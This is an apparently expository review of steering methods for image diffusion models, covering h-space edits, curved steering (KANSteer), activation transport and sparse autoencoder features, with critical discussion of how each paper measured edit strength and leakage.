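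The method applies the shift only in the early steps, when the model settles the large-scale content. Editing stops once the predicted clean image is within an LPIPS distance of 0.33 of the original picture. For a smile, editing runs from step 1,000 down to step 513. When the two texts are further apart, it continues for longer, down to step 446 for a Pixar-style face and step 321 for a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo. The sampler then runs normally, except that it adds fresh noise in the last 167 steps to improve fine detail. To edit a photograph, the method first runs the sampler backwards to find starting noise that reproduces it.

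### One vector for every face and every step

Kwon and colleagues claimed that the same shift has the same effect on different pictures, a property they called homogeneity. They optimised a smile shift on one photograph and added it to others, and the people in those photographs smiled too. A shift learned in the same way for the predicted noise distorted the other photographs. Averaging the bottleneck shifts from 20 pictures gave nearly the same result as computing a separate shift for each picture.

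The second claim was that the edits are linear. Multiplying the smile shift by larger numbers gradually widened the smile, and negative numbers reversed the edit, although training had used only positive ones. The shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" also worked when added together. The evidence is rows of pictures at a few strengths, which can't establish that an attribute changes in equal steps. Work from 2026 found evidence against straight-line edits.

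Averaging the shifts over the whole editing phase and adding the resulting vector at every step produced almost the same ordinary edits to faces as using each step's own shift, with occasional small differences in the hair. The shifts were less consistent across steps for styles missing from the training photographs, such as Pixar, and the shift for each step moved further from the average as denoising went on.

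Adding random vectors as long as the smile shift changed the faces only a little and left them realistic. Random vectors three times as long produced larger changes, but the faces still looked realistic. This is convenient for editing, but it makes a realistic result poor evidence for a particular vector, since a random one would also have given a realistic face.

These tests were easier because each model was trained on a narrow collection of images, such as celebrity portraits, dogs, churches or bedrooms. In the portraits, the mouth is nearly always in the same place. The averaged shift keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 patches, so it can put a smile where mouths usually are. The same shift might fail on a picture with a small face in one corner, a problem that *CASteer* avoids by averaging over patches.

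### Finding directions without text

Haas and colleagues looked for directions without naming a concept first. One of their methods, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which the activations of many pictures vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. A person then moves pictures along each direction to see what changes. Several directions had recognisable effects that carried over from one face to another, but directions were harder to interpret in models that generate churches and bedrooms.

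Another method finds directions for a single picture by looking for small changes to the bottleneck that have the largest effect on the model's output. These effects are described by the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the output changes in response to a tiny change in each number in the bottleneck. For a 256 × 256 pixel picture, the table would have more than six billion entries, so the method estimates the main directions without storing it. A direction with a large effect may change more than one attribute or part of the face.

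Haas and colleagues also used a classifier to build directions for named attributes, and found that glasses, age and gender were entangled, as they had been in GANs. They separated the directions by projection removal, which Shen and colleagues had called conditional manipulation. They measured the result with CLIP scores, although these scores are weak on single attributes.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, used h-space to guide edits to the noisy image itself. They looked for changes to the noisy image that would have a large effect at the bottleneck. But they found that the space of noisy images is warped, and stronger edits required many small steps, recomputing the direction along the way. In h-space, an editor can strengthen an edit by multiplying the shift.

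Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, trained their directions by a guessing game:

1. Generate a picture from random noise.
2. Generate a second picture from the same noise, using Asyrp to shift it by a random amount along one of the candidate directions (256 for celebrity faces).
3. Have another network look at both pictures and guess which direction was used and how far the picture moved.
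4. Adjust the directions and the guessing network together so that the guesses improve.

Directions are easier to tell apart when they cause clearly different changes, but also when they ruin the picture in recognisable ways. In early attempts, the method turned every handwritten digit into the same meaningless pattern. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by adding a discriminator, as in a GAN, to penalise shifted pictures that looked different from the model's normal output.

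For celebrity faces, the guessing network identified the right direction 93% of the time, compared with 0.4% by chance. Sixteen assessors with a background in computer vision also judged the directions, accepting one only if the change was smooth, consistent across eight examples and easy to interpret. On average, they accepted 52% of directions for handwritten digits but only 28% for celebrity faces. Evidently, a direction that the network can identify may still mean little to a person. Some directions combined attributes, such as the thickness and width of a digit. Zhang and colleagues showed only directions that seemed approximately disentangled and offered no correction for the others. They also repeated the tests of homogeneity and consistency across steps, but on only two editing examples.

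### Measuring what else changed

Kwon and colleagues compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each edit. Eighty people judged 40 sets of pictures. For smiling and sad faces, they found Asyrp's edit more natural in 88% of comparisons and preferred its picture overall in 95%. For Pixar and Neanderthal faces, those two figures were 60% and 63%. The researchers did not ask them whether the edits had also changed the person's apparent age or gender.

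Asyrp also scored higher on a CLIP-based measure of how well edits moved pictures in the direction of the text, but its training optimised something close to this. The measure nearest to leakage was segmentation consistency. A separate network labels the parts of a picture, such as hair and skin, and the score is the agreement between the labels before and after the edit. DiffusionCLIP scored higher on all five facial edits, with 91.4% against Asyrp's 89.0% for smiling and 89.9% against 76.5% for Pixar. Kwon and colleagues attributed Asyrp's lower scores to desirable changes of shape, since a smile has to move the mouth. That is plausible, but longer hair would lower the score just as a wider mouth does, and wrinkles wouldn't affect it.

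Zhang and colleagues used FID to compare generated faces with real photographs. Shifting the faces along random directions raised FID only from 15.79 to 16.70, which suggests that the faces remained realistic but provides little evidence about leakage.

In *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024), Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues ran a more direct test on 5,000 celebrity photographs. For each edit, they marked the part of the face meant to change and divided the change outside it by the change inside. They also used a face-recognition network to measure how much each person still looked like themselves. In their own method, they search for directions that affect one region, such as the eyes, and remove the components shared with other regions.

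| Edit | Measure | Asyrp | Haas's image-specific directions | Region-specific directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close eyes | Identity (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| | Outside/inside change (lower is better) | 3.95 | 5.18 | 2.87 |
| Smile | Identity | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| | Outside/inside change | 4.32 | 4.30 | 2.73 |
| Red lips | Identity | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| | Outside/inside change | 3.75 | 6.61 | 3.26 |
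| Gaze | Identity | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| | Outside/inside change | 6.04 | 4.05 | 3.07 |

In the accompanying pictures, Asyrp's smile edit changed one person's gender and removed another's hand. White's smile vector had also changed gender, because of the labelled photographs used to compute it. Asyrp uses CLIP instead to define a smile, so associations that CLIP learned from captioned pictures could have a similar effect, but Kouzelis and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

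The ratios add up the change over each area, and the mouth or eyes occupy a small part of the picture, so a ratio of 4 doesn't mean that each pixel outside the region changed four times as much as each pixel inside it. The comparison also used the same nominal strength for every method, whereas Wu and colleagues had matched the size of the edit for StyleGAN2. Haas's directions often failed to close the eyes fully, and a weaker edit preserves more of the person's identity. Still, the region-specific method had the lowest ratio for all four edits. It helps less with age or gender, which affect the whole face.

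### Models that can draw anything

Stable Diffusion also has a U-Net, so researchers could try h-space in a model trained on far more varied pictures. In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) generated pictures from a prompt that included a concept, such as a person's gender, then removed the concept from the prompt. They trained a vector at the bottleneck so that the model could reconstruct the original pictures from the shortened prompt. They used one vector per concept for all steps, citing earlier work for the consistency across steps that this requires.

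Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, found that this consistency does not extend to vectors built only by recording activations. In ordinary generation, the bottleneck activations for a prompt were noisy, entangled and strongly dependent on the step. The vectors in the earlier studies worked across steps because they were trained to produce a particular edit. Zeng and colleagues got usable vectors without such training by adding a module that lets Stable Diffusion predict the finished picture in a single step, and recording the bottleneck activations during that step. They subtracted the activation for "a portrait of a man" from the one for "a portrait of a woman" and added the difference to a king, a farmer and a scientist, all of whom became women. The evidence for these edits, as for most of those by Kwon and colleagues, is a few pictures. The method also needs the U-Net's narrow middle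 layer, which diffusion transformers don't have. Zeng and colleagues left those models to future work.

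## Curly hair and ageing: what happens between no edit and full edit

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each high-level concept as a straight direction in its activations. In 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic set out two claims within this hypothesis, which Hewitt (2026) quotes in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. "Composition as addition" means that adding the vectors for two concepts gives both concepts. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector represents more of the concept. Anyone who expects hair to become steadily curlier as they increase the strength is relying on the second claim. The widening smiles that Kwon and colleagues produced in h-space seemed to support that claim.

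In October 2026, Butt, Skierś and colleagues tested the claim on FLUX.1, using concepts with recognisable stages between no edit and full edit. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes the test and KANSteer, their alternative to a straight vector.

### Five levels of curliness

Each concept had five ordered levels. Hair could be straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly or coily, and a man could be preteen, teenage, a young adult, middle-aged or elderly. For each random seed, all five pictures started from the same noise and only the words for the level changed, so the differences between the activations came mostly from the level.

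Butt and colleagues recorded these activations at block 18 of the diffusion transformer. FLUX.1 cuts a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches, and each block adds a list of 3,072 numbers to every patch. When they deleted what block 18 adds, the later blocks could not recover the requested curls, expression or season. In a few patches, the block's contribution was more than a hundred times as long as the median. Deleting these contributions made no visible difference, but they would have dominated any fit that minimises squared errors, so the researchers left out the largest 1%.

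The intermediate levels did not lie on the straight line between the first and the last. Butt and colleagues took the displacement from the first level to each intermediate one and computed how much of it was perpendicular to that line. The score is 0 for a level on the line and 1 for a displacement entirely perpendicular to it. Every intermediate level scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7. Butt and colleagues conclude that at best 30% of the displacement usually lies along the line, but this is true only if the score compares squared lengths. They call it a norm, and if it compares plain lengths, a score of 0.7 leaves 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the squared length along the line. They don't make clear which they used, but the levels are well off the line in either case.

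In the pictures, as the strength of a straight vector increased, hair stayed straight for most of the range and then suddenly curled. Similarly, a young face stayed young and then became elderly, with little in between.

### Moving along a curve

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the five hair levels formed an arch, with straight hair at (0, 0), slightly wavy at (1, 3), wavy at (2, 4), curly at (3, 3) and coily at (4, 0). The vector from straight to coily is (4, 0). Adding half of it to straight hair gives (2, 0), which is far from wavy hair, and adding more or less of the vector gets no closer.

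KANSteer follows the arch instead. It describes the concept as a curve γ(z), where the single number z gives the position along the curve. In the example, γ(z) = (z, 4z − z²), with z running from 0 for straight hair to 4 for coily. To edit an activation x by a strength α, KANSteer takes four steps:

1. An encoder, which is a small network, reads x and estimates its position z.
2. The method adds α to z.
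3. A decoder computes the two points on the curve, γ(z) and γ(z + α).
4. The method adds the difference between the points to the activation:

$$x' = x + \gamma(z+\alpha) - \gamma(z)$$

With α = 1, straight hair moves by (1, 3) and wavy hair by (1, −1), so the direction of the edit depends on how curly the hair already is. Because the method adds only a difference, it leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the face and background contribute (5, 1), the activation for straight hair goes from (5, 1) to (6, 4), which still includes that (5, 1).

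Ordinary steering is the special case in which the curve is straight. If γ(z) = c + zw for some fixed vectors c and w, then

$$\gamma(z+\alpha)-\gamma(z) = [c+(z+\alpha)w]-[c+zw] = \alpha w$$

The position z cancels, and every activation moves by the same vector multiplied by the strength.

To fit the curve, Butt and colleagues used 800 seeds per concept, each at five levels, for a total of 4,000 pictures. The five levels form ten pairs, and for each pair, training compares the difference between two points on the curve with the actual difference between the activations. Training also penalises the encoder for putting the levels in the wrong order. The encoder and decoder are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which are built from learned functions of one variable. The decoder has one such function for each of the 3,072 numbers in an activation vector. When generating a picture, the method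 adds the edit at every block from 18 onward, after rescaling it to the typical size of that block's activations.

### Does the curve give better pictures?

Butt and colleagues compared the curve with a straight vector on ten concepts, using 600 new seeds per level. These are the averages for FLUX.1-schnell, a distilled version of the model, with one denoising step:

| Measure | Straight vector | Curve |
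|---|---|---|
| FID against pictures prompted for each level (lower is better) | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| Directional CLIP (higher is better) | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| Similarity to the picture prompted for the same level and seed (higher is better) | 0.856 | 0.902 |
| LPIPS from the unedited picture | 0.243 | 0.228 |

The researchers then used the same curves, without refitting them, in two other versions of FLUX.1. They measured directional CLIP, which is the cosine between the change in the picture's CLIP vector and the change in the text's. It rose from 0.086 to 0.149 in the four-step version and from 0.053 to 0.110 in FLUX.1-dev, which takes 50 steps. FID in FLUX.1-dev fell from 46.7 to 33.8.

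The small fall in LPIPS is hard to interpret because LPIPS measures the requested change as well as leakage. For four of the ten concepts, it was higher with the curve. At the last level of the butterfly concept, for example, the straight vector had an LPIPS of 0.068 and the curve 0.229. But the straight vector's directional CLIP was only 0.012, compared with 0.108 for the curve, so its LPIPS was evidently low because it hardly turned the caterpillar into a butterfly. "Slightly wavy" hair is a fairer comparison because both methods changed the picture by about the same amount (LPIPS of 0.252 and 0.260). The curve's directional CLIP there was more than twice the straight vector's.

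Ageing on FLUX.1-dev shows the jump in numbers:

| Level | LPIPS, straight | LPIPS, curve | Directional CLIP, straight | Directional CLIP, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenage | 0.123 | 0.088 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Young adult | 0.140 | 0.055 | 0.037 | 0.084 |
| Middle-aged | 0.493 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.241 |
| Elderly | 0.634 | 0.285 | 0.259 | 0.306 |

With the straight vector, LPIPS barely changes between teenager and young adult, then more than triples at middle age. The curve lowers the middle-age value from 0.493 to 0.142. Butt and colleagues highlight this as the result for the "middle attribute", but middle-aged is the fourth of five levels. At young adult, the third level, the curve lowers LPIPS from 0.140 to 0.055. The curve isn't perfectly even, since its directional CLIP also rises most at middle age.

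For each level and method, the researchers chose the strength that best matched the level's prompt on a separate set of pictures. Neither table therefore shows what a user would see when raising the strength in equal steps, but uneven spacing of the strengths can't explain the straight vector's lower scores. The researchers also fitted the straight vector to the same five levels as the curve. This may have made it less accurate at the far end, where a vector computed from the first and last levels alone might do better. In the one-step hair test, the largest gap in similarity to the prompted picture was at coily, the last level, where the straight vector scored 0.803 and the curve 0.915.

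On new activations in the one-step model, the curve failed to explain 47% of the variation between levels, compared with 62% for the straight vector. Over the full range, a straight line missed 25% of the variation along the hair curve and 14% along the curve for facial expressions, but over short stretches the curves were nearly straight. A fixed vector can therefore work well for a small change and fail for a large one, as it did in StyleGAN.

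The test provides less evidence about leakage. The ageing prompt describes a man with short black hair in a black T-shirt, but no classifier checked whether he kept the same face shape or ethnicity. Lower FID and higher similarity to the prompted pictures show that the curve reproduces the effect of prompting more closely. Like an averaged vector, the curve will also pick up any other attribute that the model regularly changes along with age.

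### Beyond the fitted range

Butt and colleagues then fitted both methods to only the first three of the five levels and tried to reach all five. For hair, those three levels were straight, slightly wavy and wavy. At higher strengths, the curve still produced curly and coily hair, while the straight vector produced artefacts. Averaged over the concepts, FID was 61.7 for the curve and 89.1 for the straight vector, and directional CLIP was 0.110 and 0.050 respectively.

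Each of the decoder's functions loses its flexible part outside the range it was fitted on and continues as a simple smooth function. This worked better than extending a straight line, but it can't predict a new bend. Its FID of 61.7 is also worse than the 47.9 the straight vector achieved when fitted on all five levels. An editor who wants coily hair would do better to include it in the training pictures than to extrapolate.

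### Smoother edits without a fitted curve

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) obtain gradual edits from straight vectors in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*. They add the vector to the output of the text encoder, the network that converts the prompt into numbers for the image generator. They change only the numbers for the relevant words, so they might add a vector for smiling to the numbers for "man". If the vector is too weak, nothing happens, and if it is too strong, the picture drifts away from the original.

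They therefore search for suitable strengths, starting with a few evenly spaced values and measuring the perceptual distance between neighbouring pictures. Where the distance is too large, they add a strength halfway between the two. They then adjust the inner values to even out the distances, and finally discard strengths whose pictures are too close to the unedited one or too far from it. Ekin and Gandelsman found that the result outperformed other methods that need no training and was comparable to some that do.

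This doesn't contradict the result for hair and ageing. The text encoder comes before the image network, and the image network's layers can turn a straight path through the numbers that encode the text into a curved path at block 18. If the change is a true jump, with no strength that gives wavy hair, the search won't find one by trying more values around the jump. Equal perceptual distances also don't guarantee equal changes in curliness.

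Their method can also leak. When the prompts used to build an age vector compared young women with old men, making a person older also changed the person's gender. They corrected this by balancing the prompts for gender and averaging only the numbers for the words "young" and "old". Ten years earlier, White had balanced the photographs used to build a smile vector for the same reason.

Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, instead trained a small network that uses the prompt to compute how to rescale and shift activations in the U-Nets of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. It acts mainly in the late denoising steps, when the model settles texture and appearance. A single number sets the strength, and at 0 the model's behaviour is unchanged. For all four painting styles they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, raising the strength always added more of the style and made the picture less similar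 to the original.

An edit can move in the right direction at every step but by uneven amounts. For Art Nouveau, raising the strength from 0 to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 gave style shifts of 0.0125, 0.0240 and 0.0449, so the last step added nearly twice as much as either of the others. When Wu and Summa reduced their method to one fixed direction, it achieved only about 69% of the style shift while preserving the original picture equally well. Letting the direction vary therefore helped, as it did in KANSteer, although Wu and Summa's direction varied with the prompt and KANSteer's with the position along a curve.

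In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for age, emotion, size and five other concepts in models that generate pictures as a sequence of tokens, as they do text. A vision-language model compared each edited picture with the original and chose the one that showed more of the concept. As the strength of the edit increased, the share of correct choices rose and then levelled off, and quality dropped noticeably only beyond that point. But an age edit counts as a success even if the person looks only slightly older. The share can therefore reach its maximum while the edit is still weak, and it can't be used to detect a jump from young to elderly.

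### A scale from 0 to 1

The strength of an ordinary concept vector has no natural maximum. A value of 2 might add a slight sketch style in one model and ruin the picture in another. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) defines a scale on which 0 means no edit and 1 means a full edit. Its method, activation transport, starts from two sets of prompts, for example ordinary captions and the same captions with cyberpunk tags. It then fits a function that makes activations from the first set resemble those from the second.

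The method treats each number in the activation separately. It sorts the values from each set, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on up to the largest, and fits a straight line T(a) = ωa + β through the pairs. Suppose one number averages 2 with ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 5 with cyberpunk prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ordinary steering adds the difference between the averages, 3, which moves a value of 4 to 7. A value of 7 is four standard deviations above the cyberpunk average and very unlikely in a real cyberpunk picture. The fitted line, T(a) = 0.5a + 4, moves 4 to 6, which is two standard deviations above the cyberpunk average, just as 4 was two above the ordinary average.

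The strength λ sets how far each value moves towards its destination:

$$a' = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a)$$

With λ = 0.5, the value of 4 in the example becomes 5. The method fits a map for the first layer, applies the edit there, and reruns the model before fitting the next layer's map, so each map accounts for earlier edits.

When Rodríguez and colleagues used transport on language models, the concept appeared most often at λ ≈ 1, as intended. The best strength was about 2.5 when they added the difference in averages instead, and about 5 for a vector based on a classifier. In images, transport also gave the strongest style at λ = 1 with both SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, while the classifier-based vector needed a strength of 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX.

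They tested six styles, including anime, sketch and watercolour, on 512 captions. On SDXL, the share of pictures that CLIP classified as having the style rose from about 12% without the edit to about 95% at full strength. The pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. A share that rises gradually over many pictures doesn't prove that each picture changes gradually, because each could change abruptly at a different strength. The evidence for individual pictures is rows of examples, such as a cat on a keyboard that becomes more cyberpunk as λ increases.

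Transport can also remove objects. Given a prompt such as "a pink elephant is missing", SDXL often draws the elephant anyway. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps from prompts that mention the elephant to prompts that don't, and in their example the elephant fades as λ goes from 0 to 1. For removal, they leave an activation value unchanged if it lies outside the range of the training examples, since the map may be unreliable there.

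The scale sets the end point of the edit, but each activation moves in a straight line from its old value to its new one as λ increases. In the hair example, λ = 0.5 would still move the activation from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and miss wavy hair at (2, 4). A separate map fitted from straight to wavy hair would reach this intermediate level, but the editor would then need one map per level.

### Training all the layers together

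Fitting one layer at a time doesn't account for how each map affects the layers after it. LinEAS, which Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) introduced in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, trains the maps for all layers together. At every layer, training compares the distribution of the edited activations with that of the target activations, then adjusts all the maps to reduce the total difference. An optional penalty leaves as many activation values as possible unchanged. LinEAS uses the same scale from 0 to 1, and 32 prompts of each kind are enough to train it. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) builds on LinEAS by learning how strongly to steer each input.

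On DMD2, an image generator that needs only one denoising step, the CLIP score for the style was 0.30 with LinEAS and 0.29 with the earlier transport method. Pictures from the two methods were about equally similar to the unedited ones. The difference was larger when ten participants compared pictures from LinEAS, the earlier method and the classifier's vector. Asked to choose the picture that best combined the prompt and the style while staying faithful to the original, they chose LinEAS 63.3% of the time. These results concern the quality of the edit, not whether it was gradual.

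The researchers also tested whether applying two maps in succession would produce both concepts, but only in a language model. With concepts such as "elephant" and "fishing", the earlier transport method produced both in 1.3% of texts and LinEAS in 19%. Asking for both in the prompt produced them in 17%. Each method was far better at producing one concept alone, at 82% for the earlier one and 73% for LinEAS without the penalty, so edits that work separately evidently don't always work together.

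### One vector, four tasks

In November 2026, Hewitt built counterexamples to both of Olah's claims. The first is a single vector v in a language model, with four strengths α₁ to α₄. Adding v at each strength makes the model perform a different task, such as writing in a negative tone. If scaling a vector changed only the intensity of a behaviour, the four strengths should have given four degrees of the same behaviour. The second is a pair of vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

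Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which adjusted them until they had the required effects. This proves that such vectors exist, but not that a vector built from the difference between two averages is likely to behave in the same way. Hewitt rejects the objection that the trained vectors are unnatural, arguing that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and that trained vectors tend to steer better while preserving output quality. Hewitt adds that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely enough to exclude the counterexamples. But an editor who computes a glasses vector from pairs of prompts has not searched for one that produces a different edit at double strength. Hewitt's result gives that editor a reason to test every strength, but it isn't evidence that the vector will fail.

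Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation*, a second study of language models, covers ordinary steering vectors. It tested whether the vector for a concept contains the matching feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as sums of learned features. Across 950 concepts and four ways of building the vectors, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. A vector can therefore change what a model does without resembling the feature the autoencoder assigns to the concept. The mismatch could be due to the autoencoder as much as to the vector.

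Nobody appears to have published a test like Hewitt's on an image generator. It would involve training one vector to add glasses at one strength and snow at another, or finding separate vectors for glasses and a beard whose sum changes the background instead. Such vectors may well exist, because the layers after an edit are non-linear in image generators too. In the milder case that Butt and colleagues found, straight vectors for hair and age led towards curlier hair and older faces but skipped some of the stages in between.

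## Single learned features in SDXL Turbo and FLUX

An averaged concept vector also contains whatever regularly appears with the concept, such as the dark backgrounds of baroque portraits. A sparse autoencoder might avoid this, because it learns to express each activation as a sum of a few parts, called features, that no one has to name in advance. If brushwork and dark backgrounds became separate features, an editor could add one without the other.

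### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

The encoder estimates how much of each feature an activation contains, keeps the k largest amounts and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's vector by its amount and adds up the results:

$$s = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W(h-b)+c)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i s_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

Here h is the activation, s<sub>i</sub> is the amount of feature i, and **f**<sub>i</sub> is that feature's vector. ReLU replaces negative amounts with zero. Training adjusts the feature vectors and the numbers W, b and c to bring the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. The dictionary usually holds several times as many features as the activation has numbers, so the feature vectors can't all be perpendicular.

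Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features of length 1: red (1, 0), round (0, 1) and apple (0.6, 0.8). Let b and c be zero, and let the encoder take the dot product with each feature. For the activation (3.2, 4.1), the amounts are 3.2, 4.1 and 5.2. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only apple, the largest, and the reconstruction is 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16). The difference, (0.08, −0.06), is the reconstruction error.

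Subtracting the apple feature here would also remove nearly all the red and the roundness. A limit on the number of active features favors compound features like this one, because "apple" counts as one feature while "red" and "round" count as two. A learned feature can therefore be as broad as an averaged concept vector.

### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt through cross-attention. They removed each block's contribution in turn and chose the four blocks whose removal changed the pictures most. They then generated pictures for 1.5 million captions in one step each and recorded what each chosen block added to its input. With 16 × 16 patches per picture, this gave 384 million activations per block. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features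 for activations of 1,280 numbers. Early versions kept 10 features per patch, and the best version kept 160.

To switch on a feature, a user paints a mask M over some patches and sets a strength α. The method then changes the block's update Δ at patch (i, j) to

$$\Delta'_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + \alpha M_{ij}\,\mathbf{f}$$

where M is 1 inside the mask and 0 elsewhere. Surkov and colleagues used this to give a cat a tiger's texture everywhere except its ears. A negative α subtracts the feature. The edit leaves the original activation in place and adds only the feature vector, so the reconstruction error doesn't enter the picture. That error can be large. Replacing the updates of one block with their 10-feature reconstructions, without any edit, changed pictures by an average LPIPS of 0.26.

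Features in the four blocks have different effects. Those in the first block affect the composition, and some correspond to whole objects or scenes, such as spectator seating or eyewear. Features in another block add local details such as collars and buttons, and those in the last affect colour, texture and lighting. The middle block's role is unclear because changing its features has subtle effects.

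Surkov and colleagues also measured how far an edit spreads. They multiplied each feature's contribution by five and subtracted it. The contribution is zero wherever the feature is inactive, so any change there must come from later layers spreading the edit across the picture. The table shows the average colour change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 765.

| Block | Main role | Change where the feature was active | Change where it was inactive |
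|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 124.2 | 94.4 |
| mid.0 | Unclear | 39.4 | 18.5 |
| up.0.0 | Local details | 77.7 | 23.7 |
| up.0.1 | Colour and texture | 73.1 | 16.4 |

In the composition block, the inactive area changed about three quarters as much as the active area; in the colour and texture block, it changed less than a quarter as much. (The paper's caption reverses the two areas, evidently by mistake, since according to the text, features in the last two blocks act mainly where they are active.) Leakage into the rest of the picture therefore depends heavily on the feature's block. This measure doesn't detect leakage within the active area, such as a face that ages when it gains glasses.

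### From one step to many

The autoencoders were trained only on one-step generation, but they also reconstructed activations well in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the full Stable Diffusion XL model, which was run for about 20 to 25 steps. The active features changed little after the early steps. Adding a feature from the first step altered the picture greatly, while starting later preserved more of it. Colour and texture features took effect later than composition features.

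The full model also uses classifier-free guidance, which makes one noise prediction with the prompt and one without. When Surkov and colleagues added the tiger feature to both, no tiger texture appeared, even at twice the strength that otherwise worked. The guidance formula suggests why. If the feature shifts each prediction by δ, guidance of strength w gives a total shift of

$$(1+w)\delta - w\delta = \delta$$

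With a guidance weight of w = 5, the prompt's effect is multiplied by 6, but a feature added to the predictions both with and without the prompt keeps its original effect, δ. Adding the feature to the prediction with the prompt and subtracting it from the one without gives (1 + 2w)δ, or 11δ. This worked best in the paper's pictures.

They also trained an autoencoder on layer 18 of FLUX.1-schnell. Its features worked in four-step generation and in FLUX.1-dev with 25 steps when rescaled and added at every layer from 18 onwards. Butt and colleagues later added their curved edits in the same way. The evidence for FLUX consists of example pictures.

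### Turning a bunny into a pig

For a more systematic test, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a set of 296 edits in nine categories, such as changing an object, a pose or a background. Each edit has two prompts, for instance "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig". The test works as follows:

1. Generate both pictures from the same noise, and use a segmentation model to outline the bunny and the pig.
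2. Average each feature's amount inside each outline, and divide by the total for all features.
3. Rank the features by the pig's share minus the bunny's.
4. Generate the bunny again, adding the features most typical of the pig and subtracting those most typical of the bunny.

They varied the strength and number of features, and plotted LPIPS distance from the original picture against CLIP similarity to the new prompt. At the same LPIPS, features gave higher CLIP similarity than individual neurons or a simple form of steering in every category except deleting objects. Deleted objects often reappeared elsewhere in the picture, as a laptop did when they tried to remove it from a lion's table.

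These results don't establish that one feature leaks less than an averaged concept vector. An edit could move 160 features at once, and choosing them required a finished picture of the pig. The steering baseline copied the pig picture's updates into the new picture and subtracted the bunny's, so it used one pair of pictures instead of a vector averaged over many pairs. Surkov and colleagues called even this baseline "highly effective". As more features moved at normal strength, the edit approached the baseline, apart from the reconstruction error, so features gave finer control over how much to transfer.

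### A dictionary in which 99% of the features were dead

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues trained larger dictionaries on FLUX.1-schnell in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (May 2025). They used the full activation at a layer, which is the sum of everything earlier layers had added. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they almost never became active, and fewer than 1,000 remained in use.

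This happened because a few directions contained most of the variation. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation of 100 and another has one of 1. An error of a tenth of a standard deviation in the first adds 10² = 100 to the squared error, while ignoring the second entirely adds 1. Training therefore devotes features to the first direction, even if the second determines whether a person wears a hat. The imbalance also makes reconstruction scores misleading, since the mostly dead dictionaries could still explain more than 60% of the variance.

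Shabalin and colleagues corrected this by subtracting the mean from the activations, rotating them so that their coordinates were uncorrelated, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Both directions in the example then count equally. The share of dead features fell below 30%. Skipping the rotation worked about as well.

They steered by adding a feature's vector to a rectangle of patches. The pictures often changed as expected, but only when the prompt was already related to the feature. For example, an anime feature affected "A cartoon" but not "A person". Adding a feature in all seven denoising steps caused visible artefacts, so they used only the first five. Subtraction sometimes worked, but it removed only small details and needed much more complex prompts. They suggest that a feature at this depth has little effect unless earlier layers have prepared a related picture.

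### Features in the text encoder

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) moved the autoencoder to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. They kept the features that responded to nouns, adjectives and adverbs, about 10% of the total. For each one, they generated four pictures with the feature strengthened and asked a vision-language model what had changed. The labels included "elderly", "sunglasses" and "anime".

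Olson and colleagues then measured CLIP similarity for 100 pairs of a prompt and an attribute. The unedited pictures scored 0.264 against the original prompts, and the steered pictures scored 0.216. Adding the attribute's name to the prompt raised the steered pictures' score to 0.228, which they took as evidence that steering had added the attribute. But they didn't report how the unedited pictures scored against the longer prompt, so some of the increase could come from the wording. The fall from 0.264 to 0.216 is four times as large as the increase, which suggests that the edits also removed part of the original content.

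Stable Diffusion 3.5 was much harder to steer. It has three text encoders, and many of the features learned from their combined output had no clear meaning.

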